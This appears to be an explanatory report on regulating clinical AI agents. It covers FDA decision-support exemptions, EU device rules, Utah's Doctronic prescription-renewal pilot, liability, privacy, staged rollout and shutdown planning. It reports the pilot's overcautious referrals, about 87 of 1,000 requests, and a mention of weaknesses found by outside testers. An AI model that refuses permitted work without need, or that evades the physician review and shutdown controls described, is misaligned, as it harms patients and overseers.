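The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its developer intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January 29, explains the four conditions for an exemption:

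1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as finished test results, notes, drug labels and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

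The potassium agent easily meets the first two, because a potassium result in the chart is medical information. Software that turns a laboratory analyser's signal into a potassium level, by contrast, is a device. The FDA also treats frequent measurements differently. It exempts software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests several suitable fluids, but regulates software that checks hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for signs of decline.

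Most clinical agents will pass or fail on the last two conditions. The fourth excludes software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The third excludes software that recommends one specific treatment instead of options. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold.

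None of the FDA's examples is an agent that writes orders, so the table below is an interpretation based on the closest ones.

| What the agent does | Probable US status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a chart for a doctor | Exempt | It raises an alarm for sepsis, or advises the patient directly |
| Drafts the 40 mEq potassium order | A device, but the FDA would probably not enforce the rules | The case is urgent, or several treatments are reasonable |
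| Places the order without review | A device | Nothing short of adding a real review |

The summary should show where each fact came from and flag missing data, since the FDA recommends both. It is less clear whether the FDA's leniency covers the draft order. For a patient with mildly low potassium and no complications, the hospital's rule leaves one sensible dose. For the patient on Dyazide, several responses are reasonable, so a single draft arguably falls outside that leniency and a list of options would fit better.

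These conditions concern what the developer intends and what the software makes possible, but they do not require evidence that clinicians actually check its advice. In AMIE's clinic study, clinicians sometimes had no chance to look at its output before an appointment, yet a similar product could still give them everything they need for a review. The FDA acknowledges automation bias and says it gets worse when time is short, but its remedy is mostly to give clinicians better information. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that many diagnostic tools that probably needed FDA approval before could now reach clinics without it.

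#### The FDA's unfinished plans for agents

On August 18 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a two-dimensional risk scale based on how far the software directs or takes an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the autonomous end of the scale includes prescribing a drug and starting a set of orders. The FDA is also considering whether to model evaluation on how hospitals assess and credential physicians, and whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

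That trade would make sense only if monitoring catches problems quickly. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA also asks whether agents need extra oversight because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave less room for human review.

None of this is binding yet, and the paper is not even draft guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It contains 26 questions and has received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

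A separate federal programme certifies health record software. Since 2025 its rules have required vendors to show users how the predictive tools they supply were developed and tested. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping that requirement, so a hospital that wants this information should ask for it in the contract.

### The European rules

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, but not if it only stores records or runs simple searches. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least to class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It belongs to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to class III if it could cause death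 or irreversible harm.

An agent that drafts potassium orders would almost certainly count as a medical device in Europe, and one that summarises charts to guide treatment probably would too. The risk class there depends on the harm a decision could do, so an agent that drafts orders could fall in the same class as one that places them on its own, whereas the FDA's proposed scale would separate them.

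The EU's AI Act classes medical devices as high-risk if they contain AI and need an independent assessment. It adds duties for their makers, who must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and design for human oversight. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2, 2028. A hospital signing a contract that runs past 2027 should have the supplier commit to meeting the duties on whichever date applies.

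### Utah's test of automatic prescription renewals

Utah is testing more autonomy than these exemptions allow. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there under a state programme that lets officials waive laws for AI companies for one to three years. A patient asks its chatbot for a renewal and answers questions about the drug and their medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database, then either recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug or passes the request to a physician.

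The drug list covers about 190 common long-term medicines. It excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Doctronic's system cannot start a new drug or change a treatment.

Utah plans to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, calls it the first US state to do so. But after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, Doctronic will check 10% of cases.

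#### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months as percentages. For 1,000 requests, they work out like this:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
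| Recommended renewal | Neither was satisfied | 22 |
| Passed it to a physician | Right to do so | 193 |
| Passed it to a physician | Too cautious | 87 |

The system mostly errs towards caution, which the state's AI office calls "appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget. The 22 requests in the third row matter more for the next phase. If Doctronic checks one case in ten, about 20 of them would go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. Physicians often just wanted a confirming test result, so these requests are not necessarily mistakes, but an autonomous system would have sent them on without that result.

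Doctronic's headline 97% agreement rate counts as agreements the 43 cases that a second physician approved after the first disagreed. Only disagreements got a second review, so that review could raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease, the reviewer would probably miss it too.

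According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians were to review the first 250 patients, which is a small sample. By the rule of three, even if they found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The article also criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing results. Utah has since published the data and begun an independent review.

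About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. It also said the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's main argument for the pilot is that people stop taking their medicines, partly because renewals are a nuisance, and some die as a result. No published result yet shows that its patients take their medicines more reliably.

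#### The argument over missing charts

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the pilot had launched, and in April it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone should look for side effects, new interactions and signs that the dose is wrong. A pharmacy critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) said that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system cannot.

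State officials refused to stop the pilot, though they later set up a working group with the board. Their fullest reply is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which addresses whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record. The office accepts that the record can show failing kidneys, a new diagnosis or a drug that another doctor has stopped, and that pharmacy databases don't reliably contain this information. But it argues that ordinary renewals often happen without it. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give emergency refills from the pharmacy's own records. A strict requirement would also shut out some patients who have no regular doctor, a group that includes about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate.

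The office therefore recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and write down the reason if they refuse. This is a reasonable compromise for low-risk drugs. The office also claims that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record matters most, but some drugs that depend on chart data were evidently still on it. In the same memorandum, the office calls for removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and for laboratory tests alongside renewals of some blood thinners and of chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can lower potassium. A record of past refills would not show, for example, that a patient taking chlorthalidone had a potassium of 3.1.

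#### Expansion and federal law

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's programme also included the companies Legion Health, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Legion has a 12-month pilot for refills of psychiatric drugs. In PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, the University of Utah psychiatrist Brent Kious says the benefits of such refills "may be overstated".

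A state cannot waive federal device law. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals is a device, so a system like Doctronic's seems to need the agency either to permit it or to choose not to intervene. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. That makes the pilot possible, but other companies cannot safely treat the FDA's position as a precedent, because the agency could decide differently for riskier drugs.

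### Who pays when an agent harms a patient

If an agent's potassium order injures a patient, that patient could sue several parties. The table lists the likely claims under ordinary US liability law.

| Party | Likely claim | What courts have yet to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Signed an order that a careful clinician would have stopped | How closely a clinician must check an agent's draft |
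| Hospital | Employed the clinician, or chose and supervised the agent badly | Whether skipping local tests is negligent |
| Record vendor | Supplied a faulty connection or display | How far its contract can shift the cost to the hospital |
| Model developer | Supplied a defective product | Whether a language model is a "product", and who is at fault when others build on it |

When an agent drafts an order for a clinician to approve, the clinician's name stays on the decision, so the clinician is the easiest person to sue. This seems unfair if the hospital gives them 20 seconds to review each draft. Holding the clinician liable would also be a poor way to prevent errors, because the clinician can't change the agent or the workload.

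Responsibility is even less clear when no clinician signs. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI takes on the doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* adds that the pharmacist's responsibility is also uncertain, since pharmacists have their own duty to question a bad prescription and may not know that an AI renewed it.

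Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. A hospital should check its own contracts for similar clauses, which could leave it paying the whole cost of a mistake, however confident the supplier is in its product.

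The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

### Privacy law and the agent's logs

In the United States, HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, with any company that handles patient data on its behalf. According to AJMC (2026), OpenAI offers this agreement for ChatGPT for Healthcare, along with audit logs and customer-controlled encryption keys, and does not train its models on content shared there. In Europe, the GDPR gives health data special protection. A hospital needs a legal basis for each use of the data and a contract with any outside company that processes it.

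A hospital can avoid sending charts to an outside company by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as the Belgian hospital described below does. It still has to control which staff and software can see the data.

Safety monitoring can conflict with privacy. To investigate a wrong potassium order, the hospital needs the full log of what the agent read and did, which may contain large parts of the patient's chart. Every saved log is another copy of that information that someone could steal or misuse. The hospital should protect these logs as carefully as the health record and decide in advance how long to keep them.

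### Bringing an agent into use in stages

In the opinion article *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) argue that good results from a model tested alone do not show that it improves care, and that a hospital needs evidence of both good performance and improved care before it gives a system more autonomy. No trial has compared routes to deployment, but the steps they recommend address failures that other studies have measured.

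The first is silent running, in which the agent works on current patients' records but only reviewers see its output. They compare it with what the clinicians did and with the full chart. This exposes local problems, such as an unfamiliar potassium code, before they can affect anyone. Silent running can take longer than a hospital expects. To show that fewer than 1% of potassium drafts contain a serious error, the hospital needs about 300 drafts without one. If one patient in 20 needs potassium, the agent has to check about 6,000 patients to produce that many.

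The hospital also needs a supervised pilot, perhaps on one ward, because silent running cannot show how clinicians will react to the drafts. The pilot should record how often clinicians correct a draft, how long they take and which errors they miss. Planting some errors in the drafts would help, provided a second person removes them before they reach a patient.

Permissions can then grow one action at a time. An agent that reads potassium results reliably might be allowed to draft orders, and later to order a repeat test without a signature. Patil and colleagues recommend defining which actions the agent may take, where a person must approve them and how staff can reverse them. Success at one level is weak evidence that the agent will succeed at the next. Utah's first phase, for instance, tests the AI together with a physician who sees every case, but in the second phase the physician sees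 only one case in ten.

#### Testing again after every update

A supplier can change an agent by replacing the model behind it, even if the hospital changes nothing. The hospital should have a contractual right to advance notice, and should keep a fixed set of local cases to test both the old and new versions.

The average score is not enough to judge an update, because a version with a higher score can still make new errors. Suppose the old version gets 285 of 300 cases right and the new one gets 288. The new version could have fixed 12 old errors and introduced nine new ones. If all nine involve patients with failing kidneys, the hospital should refuse the update. Since agents vary from run to run, each case needs several attempts to separate real changes from chance. New prompts, tools, laboratory codes and dosing rules can introduce errors just as a new model can, so they also require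 a re-test.

#### What a Belgian hospital learned about feedback

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the Epic system of a Belgian university hospital. It runs on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and answers questions from patient data, hospital documents and medical literature. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with it, and 64% of the physicians used it daily. The hospital then offered it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations, mostly to find information or get help with documents.

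The pilot physicians averaged about 17 conversations each in their month, while later users averaged about three a month. Some later users probably joined partway through, but the pilot group was clearly more enthusiastic than the average user. A hospital that bases its estimates on volunteers will overestimate how much everyone else uses an agent, and perhaps how carefully they check it.

Users also gave less feedback after the pilot, which a hospital that counted complaints could have mistaken for an improvement. Yuksel concludes that voluntary reports have to be supplemented with automated monitoring. The study did not measure patients' health or the number of wrong answers, so steady use shows that clinicians found the assistant convenient but doesn't show that it was safe.

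Reviewing a random sample would help because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The Belgian assistant handled about 3,000 conversations a month. If 3% contained a serious error, a random sample of 100 would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At an error rate of 0.5%, the probability falls to 39%. Random review is therefore good at finding common problems, but the hospital needs automatic checks and incident reports to find rare ones.

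#### Incidents and shutdown

US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that may involve a medical device, but this duty does not cover software that is exempt from the device rules. If a chart summary omits an allergy and a patient dies, federal device law may not require anyone to tell the FDA or the other hospitals that use the same product. Hospitals can partly close this gap by requiring suppliers to report serious incidents to all their customers. A useful report would include the agent's trajectory, the model version and the name of whoever approved the action.

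The hospital should also decide beforehand which events would make it switch the agent off, such as a single order for the wrong patient, and give someone on every shift the authority to do it. Revoking the agent's access token stops new requests, but staff still have to deal with its unsigned drafts and active orders. They also need to practise working without the agent, or the hospital may hesitate to switch it off when it should.
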